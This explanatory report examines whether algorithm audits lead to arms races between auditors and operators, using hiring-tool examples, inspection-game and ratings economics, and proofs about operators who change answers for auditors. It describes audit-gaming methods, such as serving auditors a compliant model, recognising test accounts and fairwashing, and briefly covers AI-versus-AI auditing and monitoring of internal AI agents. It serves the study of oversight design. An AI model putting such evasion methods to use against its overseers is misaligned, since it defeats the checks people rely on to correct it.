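# Honest and dishonest algorithm auditors: whether an arms race is likely, and how audit regimes respond

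## What an algorithm audit is and how it can be made dishonest

An algorithm audit is a check of an automated system against stated criteria, and it usually ends in a written report. The systems range from social media feeds to software that scores loan applicants. The criteria may come from anti-discrimination law, an industry standard or a company's advertising claims. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the system, and the auditor is the person or body that checks it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour, within a broader process of accountability. Accountability gives the operator and the auditor a stake in the result, because somebody may act on it.

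That stake tempts both operators and auditors to cheat. An operator can make its system behave well only during the test, and an auditor can report a better result than the evidence supports. Honest auditors can develop better detection methods, and cheats can adapt to those. Whether this becomes an arms race, with each side repeatedly responding to the other, depends on who does the audit, what they can see and what they want to find.

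### A hiring tool and its pass rates

Pymetrics, an American startup, offered employers a tool for choosing which job applicants to interview. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how it worked. An employer had its high-performing staff, typically 50 to 100 people, play twelve short computer games based on psychological studies. Pymetrics then trained a statistical model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison sample. Applicants played the same games, and the model sorted them into three tiers, from "Highly Recommended" to "Not Recommended". Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who had volunteered their gender and ethnicity, and compared pass rates across gender and ethnic groups.

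The simplest such comparison is the demographic parity gap: the difference between two groups in the share of members who receive a favourable decision. If the auditor tests A men, of whom the tool recommends a, and B women, of whom it recommends b, then

gap = |a/A − b/B|

A tool that recommends 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has a gap of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 between the two rates. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as fair when the gap is within a set tolerance in either direction, and whoever commissions the audit chooses that tolerance. This tool would fail with a tolerance of 0.10 and pass with 0.20.

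American hiring guidelines use a ratio instead. Under the "four-fifths rule", the pass rate of the least successful group should be at least 0.8 times that of the most successful group. Here the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the tool fails. A tool can also fail this rule when the gap between groups is small. If it recommends 10 of 100 men and 7 of 100 women, the gap is only 0.03, but the ratio is 0.70.

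Sample size also affects how precisely an audit can measure the gap. With 100 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval around the gap of 0.15 runs from about 0.01 to 0.29. With 1,000 in each group, it narrows to between 0.11 and 0.19. The result can depend, too, on which applicants the auditor counts together. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports on Stanford research covering 4 million applications, which found that a tool can pass in aggregate while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. Even an honest auditor therefore has a good deal of room for judgement.

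### Who commissions, who pays and who reads the report

Two audits of hiring tools, both paid for by the operator, were arranged very differently. A Northeastern University team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson audited pymetrics in summer 2020. Under the terms Wilson describes in *Algorithm Audits*, pymetrics paid the university through a research contract and handed over source code, documentation and representative data. The team did not disclose its planned tests in advance and reserved the right to publish. It concluded that the software implemented the four-fifths rule as pymetrics claimed, with reasonable safeguards against human error and deliberate manipulation. Four of the resulting paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although according to a footnote they had no part in the audit's methods or results.

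The other audit concerned HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by the algorithm-auditing consultancy ORCAA, covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the consultants examined documents about one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not independently analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Brookings points out that the academics had other income and received their grant before they reported, while the consultancy depended on selling audits. It is reasonable to suspect that funding explains the difference between the audits, though two cases cannot establish it.

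An operator can also audit itself. Amazon's staff discovered that a résumé-screening system was biased against women, and the company eventually dropped it. The public learned of this only years later, from a Reuters reporter. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, observe that employees doing an internal audit can question the engineers directly and put no trade secrets at risk, but that the company can choose its own standard and keep bad results to itself.

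Some auditors work without the operator's cooperation. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) fed applicant profiles into two commercial personality predictors, Humantic AI and Crystal. Crystal frequently gave the same résumé different scores depending on whether it arrived as a PDF or as plain text. Neither company could steer such work, but the auditors could see only what a customer sees. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* therefore treats these audits as a way to find particular problems, not to judge the whole system conclusively. Operators can also obstruct them. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

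Writers on algorithm audits use the same labels for different kinds of auditor. Raji and colleagues use "third party" for ostensibly independent auditors whom someone engages. Farley and Lansang reserve the term for people who audit without permission, and call hired outsiders "external". Eticas counts an independent auditor who works alongside the developers as "internal". It is safer to ask who chose and paid the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, turn that question into a scale with four steps: self-review, a second team in the same reporting line, a separate organisation that the operator pays, and an auditor with enforceable rights of access whom someone other than the operator appoints and pays. They place most third-party algorithmic audits on the third step.

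### What the auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the standard distinctions between kinds of auditor access. In a black-box audit, the auditor submits inputs and sees only the outputs. For the hiring tool, the auditor would send in applications and note the recommendations. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the numerical score behind each recommendation. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, so they can trace its calculations and retrain it experimentally. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documents and the operator's own earlier test results.

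Auditors can also get evidence from staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should work inside an AI developer's offices, with access to systems, people and documents similar to an employee's. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

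The access an auditor needs depends on whether the operator is honest. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit more than a thousand simple classifiers. When these auditors estimated the demographic parity gap, seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by at most 0.03, while more queries typically reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

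In a second task, the operator falsified some answers by returning the classifier's response to a different input, one with similar features and the opposite result. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no decisions could not tell false answers from true ones. Its score stayed at 0.50 (0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect) however many queries it made. Access to both the classifier's underlying score and its internal layers raised the auditor's average to about 0.69. These were toy classifiers with five input features and a single method of cheating, so the figures will not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. But the auditor failed because a yes-or-no answer does not show which input produced it, and that is probably true of a hiring tool too.

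### Two kinds of dishonesty

Audit gaming is dishonesty by the operator, who changes its system, answers or data so that the test result improves but ordinary behaviour does not. Suppose the auditor sends 200 invented applications through a test account that the vendor set up. The vendor's software recognises the account and adds points to the women's scores, so that 60 men and 58 women pass. The auditor, who is careful and honest, reports a gap of 0.02, while real applicants still face a gap of 0.15.

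In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues describe how an online platform could deceive an auditor who must query it through an interface the platform controls. The platform could run a compliant model on that interface and a discriminatory one for the public. The researchers call this fairwashing, which means making an unfair system appear fair.

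An operator can cheat an audit without recognising the auditor. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that knows the published scoring rule and replaces harmful content with rewordings that score better but do the same harm. Similarly, a hiring vendor who knew that the auditor only counts recommendations could recommend extra women for jobs with no vacancies. Retraining the tool so that real applicants also faced a gap of 0.02 would be compliance, even if the vendor did it only out of fear of the audit.

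An auditor can be dishonest even when the vendor leaves the tool alone and hands over everything. Suppose the auditor measures 0.15 and reports that the tool meets the standard. Outright lies like this are risky, and there are easier ways to mislead. The auditor can test 20 men and 20 women, find that 12 men and 9 women pass, and truthfully report no statistically significant difference. It can also pool the results for all the jobs, or accept the vendor's own statistics without checking them. A dishonest auditor reports a better result than its evidence supports or avoids gathering evidence that would be unwelcome. According to Farley and Lansang, a hired auditor may keep its findings narrow and positive so that the client hires it again.

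Clients may also prefer not to know what an audit would find. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, has said that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear an audit would deprive the company of "plausible deniability".

A narrow audit is not dishonest if the auditor is open about its limits. ORCAA noted that its review was not representative of HireVue's models. Brookings objects that HireVue (2021) then announced in a press release that the audit had concluded that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

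The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls the general problem audit-washing, which means using an inadequate audit to give false assurance that a system complies with norms or laws. Either kind of dishonesty can lead to it, but it can also happen when everyone has told the truth. When the standard is weak, as critics say of New York City's hiring law, an audit can satisfy it and still be an incomplete assessment of bias (*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, 2026). BABL AI's public summary of its audit of a hiring tool (2025) mentions the "absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms. Without such standards, the auditor and client have a lot to settle between themselves.

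The two kinds call for different remedies. An auditor can counter gaming by testing without warning, comparing the answers with records of real applicants, or looking inside the model. These methods don't help if the auditor would rather not find a problem. In that case, someone else has to change who selects and pays the auditor, or check the auditor's work.

### Three possible outcomes

An arms race requires an auditor who wants to catch cheating and an operator who gains enough from cheating to continue. In the hiring example, the auditor learns about the doctored test account and sends the next batch of résumés through ordinary customer accounts. The vendor's engineers then learn to spot invented résumés, so the auditor recruits real job seekers. The exchange continues, and both sides spend more each round.

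An auditor is captured when it serves the interests of the operator it is meant to check. Either the operator looks for the auditor most likely to give a favourable report (auditor shopping), or the auditor softens its report to keep the client. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the concern that large accountancy firms might hesitate to publish a negative report on the recommender system of a platform whose finances they also audit. Capture does not lead to an arms race, because an auditor needs no new technique to be lenient.

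Under stable deterrence, the vendor could cheat but chooses not to, because the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty outweighs the gain. The auditor repeats the same checks each year, and they remain sufficient.

| What to look at | Arms race | Capture | Stable deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of cheating | New ones appear soon after each change in the tests | Crude, or unnecessary | Rare and familiar |
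| Methods of auditing | Costlier each round, in reply to particular tricks | Unchanged or thinner | Unchanged, and in regular use |
| Reports | Bursts of failures after each new test | Nearly all favourable, especially where the operator chooses and pays | Mostly favourable |
| Independent re-measurement | The difference between tested and ordinary behaviour closes, then reopens | Turns up problems missing from the reports | Agrees with the reports |
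| After a scandal | A new way to evade the new test | Little changes for operator or auditor | Penalties, then compliance |

Capture and deterrence are hard to tell apart from audit reports alone, since both produce a long run of good results. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) warns that a failure to prove bias does not show that a system is free of problems, and cites the diesel scandal, in which cars with defeat devices passed official emissions tests but polluted on the road. A second measurement by someone with no stake in the first can distinguish the two. If the hiring tool's official gap is 0.02 and a check on real applicants also gives about 0.02, deterrence is a reasonable explanation. If the check gives 0.15, either the operator gamed the test or the auditor ignored the problem.

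A claim of an arms race needs evidence of a trick, a fix, and then a further trick aimed at that fix. Researchers who publish an attack and then a defence show that escalation is technically possible, but not that operators and auditors have a motive for it. Different outcomes can also coexist within a single industry. A vendor may pay a captured auditor while in a continuing contest with journalists and academics who test its tool uninvited.

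## Economic models of auditors and the firms they check

Economic models can show when an operator and an auditor would each gain from responding to the other's last move. A modeller assigns a payoff to each act, such as cheating, checking or catching a cheat, and works out what each side would do if it acted in its own interest. The payoffs are invented, so the models cannot predict how often anyone cheats. They are better at showing which assumptions lead to escalation, and some of the results are counterintuitive.

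### The inspection game

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a family of models in which an inspected party can manipulate its data to hide illegal actions, and the inspector has too few resources to check everything. These models describe many algorithm audits fairly well.

In the simplest model, an operator decides whether to cheat and an auditor decides whether to check, and neither sees the other's decision first. Suppose cheating gains the operator g = 2. A check costs the auditor c = 1 and detects cheating with probability d = 0.5. If the auditor catches the operator, the operator keeps the gain but pays a fine of F = 10, and the auditor gains B = 8.

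No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the auditor always checks, a cheating operator expects to pay 0.5 × 10 = 5 for a gain of 2, so it complies. The auditor is then spending 1 each time to find nothing, so it stops. With no checks cheating is free, so the operator resumes, and checking becomes worthwhile again. In the game's only equilibrium both of them act unpredictably, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from changing:

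probability of a check = g/(dF) = 2/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4

probability of cheating = c/(dB) = 1/(0.5 × 8) = 0.25

The fine appears only in the formula for checking. Doubling it to 20 therefore halves the rate of checking, to 0.2, and leaves cheating at 0.25. The heavier fine would deter the operator if the auditor went on checking as before. But the auditor then has no reason to, and relaxes until cheating is worth trying again. (This assumes that the auditor does not keep the fine. If it did, a catch would be worth more and cheating would fall.)

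If the fine is again 10 but the operator gets better at concealment, so that a check detects cheating only a quarter of the time (d = 0.25), the probability of checking doubles to 0.8 and the probability of cheating doubles to 0.5. Below d = 0.2, the operator cheats even when it is certain to be checked, because the expected fine is smaller than the gain of 2. The auditor still checks every time until d falls below 0.125, when it stops checking because the return from catching cheating no longer covers the cost of the checks.

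| Case | Chance of a check | Chance of cheating | Catches per 100 rounds | Undetected cheating per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (F = 10, d = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 5 | 20 |
| Fine doubled (F = 20, d = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Better concealment (F = 10, d = 0.25) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Below the deterrence threshold (F = 10, d = 0.15) | 1 | 1 | 15 | 85 |
| Checks no longer worth their cost (F = 10, d = 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

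The number of catches is a poor measure of how well auditing works, since it can rise while the auditor is falling behind. It doubles when concealment improves, because there is much more cheating to find, and drops to zero when the auditor gives up.

When firms get better at concealment, the auditor checks more often, but the escalation stops at a new equilibrium with more concealment and more checking. The auditor also can't increase checks indefinitely. Once every round includes one, only a better test can help.

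*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − (1 − 0.32)³ = 0.686 over three. The survey recommends raising the detection rate and choosing the riskiest controls rather than hiring more auditors. The inspection game supports this, since a higher detection rate d reduces both checking and cheating. However, the three-year figure assumes that the audits are independent. If a vendor's software recognises the auditor's test account, the third audit will miss the problem for the same reason as the first.

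Cheating is also usually partial. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models operators who must remove people's data from a trained AI model. The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect, and the chance of detection depends on both. The paper assumes that the auditor knows the relevant technical facts about the AI model through official registries and investigative powers, but few auditors of hiring tools have such access.

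*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to train two AI models, one that answers programming questions and one that audits the answers. It adds a penalty for false alarms, where the auditor checks an answer that turns out to be sound. If detection is certain and the auditor gains 8 from a catch and loses 1 for each check, the paper's formula gives a misconduct rate of 12.5% with no penalty for false alarms, and 30% with a penalty of 2 for each one. Punishing auditors for false accusations therefore leads to more cheating.

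The other result is that players who adjust gradually may not settle at the equilibrium. The auditor may crack down, relax when cheating fades, and crack down again when it returns. Both sides reuse the same tricks and tests rather than inventing new ones, though from outside the cycle looks much like an arms race. Agarwal and colleagues respond by continually adjusting the rewards during training, which cut confident wrong answers by as much as 52% on programming benchmarks. Someone training a pair of AI models can change their rewards at will, but a legislature has much less freedom to change fines and auditors' fees.

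A simpler way to stop the cycle is for the inspector to announce a strategy and commit to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues discuss as "leadership". If the auditor in the example commits to checking slightly more than 40% of the time, cheating loses money in every round and a rational operator never cheats. The auditor then spends about 0.4 a round and catches nobody. This deterrence is stable only if someone keeps paying for checks that find nothing. A statutory duty to audit every year could supply the commitment, provided the test has a reasonable chance of detecting cheating.

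### When the operator pays the auditor

So far the auditor has gained 8 from a catch. If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, a catch may instead lose the auditor a client, and then it has no reason to look. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) analyses this conflict for credit rating agencies, which grade bonds and similar investments by their risk of default. The issuer, who is selling the investment, pays for the grade, and investors read it.

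In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency posts its fee, examines the investment and receives a signal that is correct with probability e, which lies between a half and one. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and no issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one.

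Reputation restrains it. Suppose the agency has seen a bad signal, publishes a good rating anyway, and the investment defaults. Investors then know that it lied and ignore it in future, which costs it profits worth R. The chance of this is e × p, because the signal must have been right and the bad investment must actually fail. So the agency inflates the rating whenever

fee > e × p × R

With e = 0.9, p = 0.2 and R = 50, the expected loss from lying is 9, so an agency lies if it charges 10 but tells the truth if it charges 8. If good times halve p, the default rate of bad investments, the expected loss falls to 4.5 and the agency lies at either fee.

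Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the rating agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. Booms bring fewer defaults and more trusting investors, and both make inflating ratings more profitable. Once the agency inflates every rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing from it and trusting ones buy too much, so the market would do better without the agency.

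In the model, adding a second agency usually makes things worse, even if both agencies are honest, because it allows auditor shopping. Suppose that each agency's signal is right 90% of the time. A single honest agency gives a bad investment a good rating in 10% of cases. With two agencies, the issuer needs only one of them to err, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With five, it would be 0.41. The issuer publishes the good rating and drops the rest, and trusting investors never learn of the others.

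Competition reduces what each agency gains by lying, because a second good rating adds less than the first and so each agency can charge less for it. But an agency that shares the market also has less future profit to lose if it damages its reputation. Two honest agencies still produce a better outcome than a single agency that inflates its ratings. In the 2010 draft, Bolton and colleagues also analyse a two-period version, in which an agency that loses its reputation loses only the next period's profit. In that version the two effects cancel, so a single agency lies in exactly the same circumstances as two would. The single agency then always gives the better outcome, because the issuer has less room to shop for ratings.

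Bolton and colleagues recommend that agencies be paid before they propose a rating, which removes their reason to inflate it, and that they be required to publish every rating, which stops issuers from shopping for a better one. Neither measure makes an agency work hard, because once it has already been paid, it would do best to skip the analysis and guess. In their draft, they therefore also recommend outside oversight of the agencies' methods. They concede that issuers and agencies could still sound each other out informally before any official rating exists.

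Reputation is probably a weaker restraint on algorithm auditors than on rating agencies. A default is public, but rejected job applicants rarely find out who got the job. For a hiring tool, p is therefore the chance that a journalist, a court or a regulator exposes the bias and connects it to the audit. If that chance is 2% instead of 20%, the expected loss in the example falls from 9 to 0.9, and lying becomes profitable for almost any fee. Bolton and colleagues also assume that investors can tell for certain after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". An algorithm auditor that chose a small sample or a lenient standard can usually claim it acted in good faith.

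### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, are more hopeful about competition because they propose that a government oversee the competitors. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators, who devise their own methods of achieving that outcome and sell their services to AI companies. Every company must hire a regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. These regulators are like auditors that can impose technical requirements and fines as well as report. They are meant to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since the government tests their results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fall short.

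Clark and Hadfield want a market in oversight because they expect something like an arms race and think public bodies would lose it. They argue that private investment can generally outpace public spending, citing the money carmakers spent on software to recognise emissions tests. A profitable market would draw capital and engineers to the regulators' side. It would also leave the government with perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies.

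They recognise that a private regulator might help its clients cheat in order to win their business. They suggest competition as one safeguard, because regulators seeking market share would have an incentive to monitor each other, "perhaps exposing" those that cheat. That incentive may be weak. Suppose one of ten equal-sized regulators proves that another is lax. The government revokes the lax regulator's licence, and its clients spread across the remaining nine. The whistleblower paid for the whole investigation but gets only about a ninth of those clients. It also needs evidence held by a rival's client, and it gains a reputation for strictness, which will put off some future clients. With only two regulators, the whistleblower would get all of its rival's clients, but the government would be reluctant to revoke a licence because that would leave a monopoly.

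The government must therefore do most of the work. In terms of the ratings model, the licence gives a lax regulator more to lose, and the government's own tests make that loss more likely. Clark and Hadfield accept this and draw the same lesson from the rating agencies. American financial rules required many investors to rely on approved agencies' ratings, while the state did little to supervise the agencies and shielded them from lawsuits. The rules came to depend so heavily on ratings that nobody believed a threat to withdraw approval. Clark and Hadfield conclude that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They see more promise in an international scheme for medical devices, in which public authorities audit the private auditors.

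### Paying auditors for vigilance

Even a government that can revoke licences has to decide how to pay for good auditing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model regulatory markets using evolutionary game theory, with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Members of each group imitate those who are doing better instead of calculating an optimal strategy, and occasionally one of them tries something else.

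Auditors are either high-quality, detecting 60% of unsafe companies at a net loss of 1, or low-quality, detecting none and breaking even. The AI companies are racing to market. A company that skips safety work gets there faster but risks a disaster, and if its auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Each company sees its auditor's quality before acting and follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only if its auditor is high-quality.

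Left alone, auditors choose low quality because it costs less. A flat subsidy changes nothing, since the government cannot tell the two types apart and both would collect it. Bova and colleagues compare two other ways of spending the money. Under a "bounty", the government pays an auditor for catching an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues (2024) rename this an "Adversarial Incentive" in the journal version. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, the formulas in the preprint give an auditor these profits:

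| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, low quality pays better in every row, partly because the bounty is small. Even when all companies are unsafe, a high-quality auditor expects to earn only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which does not cover its extra cost of 1. A bounty above 1.67 would cover it, but the scheme would still fail. Once companies learn to behave well under good auditors, those auditors have nobody to catch and lose the full 1. They stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Auditors lose their income when they deter violations, which is also why the auditor in the inspection game cannot keep cheating at zero.

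The vigilant incentive corrects the bottom row. An auditor who deters cheating keeps the payment and makes 0.2, while one who invites cheating loses it and makes nothing. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of high quality, which is 1 here. In the simulations, high-quality auditors then become common, and companies mostly behave safely as a result.

The other two rows show why the scheme still lapses from time to time. If companies drift into being safe regardless, a low-quality auditor collects 1.2 for doing nothing, so auditors grow complacent and unsafe companies eventually return. Recovery is then slow, because if companies are unsafe regardless, a high-quality auditor loses money: it keeps the payment only if it catches both of two competing companies (0.6² = 0.36). A government auditor with the same detection rate would never lapse like this, but in the model it also slows down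 companies whose risks are too small to justify the delay.

All of this depends on the government finding out what the auditors missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a missed violation with probability k. A low-quality auditor whose clients cheat then keeps the payment with probability 1 − k, and high quality pays better only if the payment multiplied by k is greater than 1. If the government finds one missed violation in four, the payment has to be more than 4 instead of more than 1. This has the same structure as the inspection game, with the auditor as the party who may cheat and the government as the inspector.

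Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model capture or collusion. They expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will evaluate them favourably, and they admit that the rewards of being first to market could outweigh any incentive a government offers. Nobody knows what detection rate real auditors would achieve. The journal version adds that the incentives have weaker effects when good auditors are only a little better than bad ones, or when there are about 10 AI companies instead of 50. The number of companies building the most advanced systems is closer to 10 than to 50.

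*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds the public to the model. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, its creators decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. If nobody can tell careful regulators from careless ones, regulators always do better by cutting corners, however severe the punishment for unsafe creators.

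Rewards for catching unsafe creators help somewhat in this model. This differs from the result about bounties because creators here do not observe the regulator before they act, so some keep taking the risk and there is always someone to catch. If all users adopt the system, the equations reduce to the inspection game. The rate of unsafe development then settles at the cost of enforcement divided by the net reward for a catch, and the punishment affects only how often regulators enforce. An audit regime that relies on catches should therefore prevent operators from knowing in advance how thorough the next audit will be.

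Reputation does better. Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who check a regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI overseen by a careless regulator. Regulators receive funding only when people adopt, so careful enforcement earns money even when every creator is safe, provided that the funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. These discerning users are the opposite of the trusting investors in the ratings model. Whether reputation restrains an auditor depends largely on whether its readers are discerning or trusting, and on whether its past record is public.

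### Assumptions behind each outcome

Deterrence requires a large enough expected fine and an auditor who still earns income when cheating stops. A binding schedule of checks, a vigilant incentive or a discerning public can provide that income or make it unnecessary. Raising the fine alone is not enough if auditors respond by checking less.

An auditor becomes captured when its income depends on pleasing the operator and exposure is unlikely. If readers also trust audit reports and the operator can choose among auditors, the operator can shop for a favorable report, and the public gets much the same misleading reports even from honest auditors.

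None of these models contains a full arms race, because neither side can invent anything. Suppose the operator in the inspection game could. At the game's starting point, the auditor checks 40% of the time and cheating earns the operator nothing on average. The operator then finds a trick that cuts the chance that a check catches cheating from 0.5 to 0.25, and the auditor does not know. The expected fine falls to 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 1, so cheating makes a profit of 1 per round. A trick that costs 3 to develop pays for itself if it works for more than three rounds. When the auditor notices and raises its checking rate to 0.8, the profit disappears and the operator needs another trick.

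Similarly, an auditor that secretly develops a test that detects all cheating earns 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 1 per check until operators learn of the test and cheat less. After that, it only breaks even on each check, as it did with the old test. The public still benefits because cheating has fallen from 25% to 12.5%, but an auditor whose income depends on catching cheats does not. Both sides profit only from surprise, which is the motive for an arms race.

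A larger fine does not remove the operator's profit from the trick. With the fine at 20 and a checking rate of 0.2, the same trick again earns the operator 0.2 × (2 − 0.25 × 20) + 0.8 × 2 = 1 a round. Spare auditing capacity does remove it. If the auditor had committed from the start to checking 80% of the time, that first trick would have earned no profit, and the operator would have needed a much better one to profit from cheating. The operator can also win the race if it finds a trick that holds detection below 0.2 and no test can raise detection again.

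## Mathematical proofs about operators who change their answers during an audit

The inspection game assumes a given chance that a check detects cheating. Since 2022, computer scientists have tried to prove how high that chance can be when the auditor can only ask questions and the operator decides how to answer. A proof covers every trick its assumptions allow, including tricks nobody has thought of yet, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

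### The black-box audit game

The operator runs one model for its users and may run another for the auditor, who sees only yes-or-no answers. The operator passes if the demographic parity gap in those answers is within the tolerance. The auditor cannot tell from the answers which model produced them.

An operator can change its system's answers during an audit, but some writing on audits leaves this possibility out. Cen and Alur write in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that people can easily behave differently during an audit, whereas the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI would behave in practice". That is true if the auditor queries the same system as everybody else. But auditors often have to use a separate interface that the operator built for them, and regulators generally have to announce an audit in advance.

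Suppose an auditor sends the hiring tool applications from 200 men and 200 women. The tool would recommend 120 of the men and 90 of the women, a gap of 0.15 in recommendation rates, and the tolerance is 0.10. The vendor changes ten of the women's rejections to recommendations, which raises their total to 100. The gap is now 0.10, so the tool passes the audit, and a compliant tool could have given the same answers.

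In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The operator knows the queries and the metric, so it can work out in advance whether its true answers would pass and, if they would not, send other answers that do. Such answers exist unless every possible set of answers fails, and an audit like that would fail honest operators too. Extra queries do not help, because the operator can falsify those answers as well, so the auditor needs information besides the operator's answers.

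### Holding the operator to its answers

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider an operator who answers truthfully during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The operator must keep its answers to the audited queries the same, since the auditor could send them again, but it can change any other answer. An audit is manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate of the gap stays accurate to within a chosen margin for every model the operator could switch to under that rule.

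An auditor who knows what family of models the operator uses can sometimes choose queries whose answers determine all the operator's other decisions. Suppose the hiring tool recommends everyone whose test score, a whole number from 1 to 100, reaches some cut-off. The auditor can find the cut-off in seven queries by repeatedly halving the range. Once the auditor knows that a score of 61 fails and 62 passes, the operator cannot change any other decision without contradicting one of those answers or abandoning the cut-off rule. Seven applicants chosen at random would usually leave several possible cut-offs, and so several possible gaps.

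If the model family has no such structure, an audit can measure the gap accurately without guaranteeing what the gap will be later. Yan and Zhang give an example in which the model always rejects one group but can accept or reject each member of the other group independently. About two dozen random queries are enough to estimate the gap to within 0.25 with 90% confidence, however large the second group is. But even if the auditor has queried half of the second group and received only rejections, the operator can start accepting the other half and move the gap by 0.5 without contradicting its earlier answers.

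The best deterministic strategy picks each query to minimise the number still needed in the worst case. Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating that number is computationally intractable, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. They also offer a more practical method, which searches for two models that agree with all the answers so far but have very different gaps, then chooses queries to rule out such pairs. The code they supplied is less general than the theory. According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), it searches only linear models and assumes two groups, so it did not suit a credit dataset with four categories of sex and marital status.

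A bigger problem is that modern models are very flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing queries beats choosing them at random. The decision on one applicant then carries no information about the decision on another. The range of gaps that remain possible after the audit is

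range = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

The gap is signed here and can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so an auditor with no information faces a range of width 2. Querying 10% of each group narrows the range only to 1.8, whichever applicants the auditor picks. An auditor that does not know the model family is in the same position, because it cannot rule out any pattern of answers.

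Real models have limits, so the researchers tested 500 configurations of four common types on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. They queried 10% of each dataset. For the most flexible configurations, the remaining range was close to 2 on the student and income data, but much smaller on the defendant data. The configurations that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so an honest operator would tend to choose an auditable model anyway. A dishonest operator could choose the least auditable configuration and, in most of the tests, lose less than 1% in accuracy. Without lying, it could then train the model to satisfy the auditor on the audited queries and serve the operator's own aims on all others.

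Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far such an operator could go. To widen the gap, it must reject people from the disadvantaged group whom it had accepted, or accept people from the favoured group whom it had rejected. If there are N such people, the auditor can make B queries, and the larger group has s members, then the operator can always widen the gap by at least

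(N − B)/s

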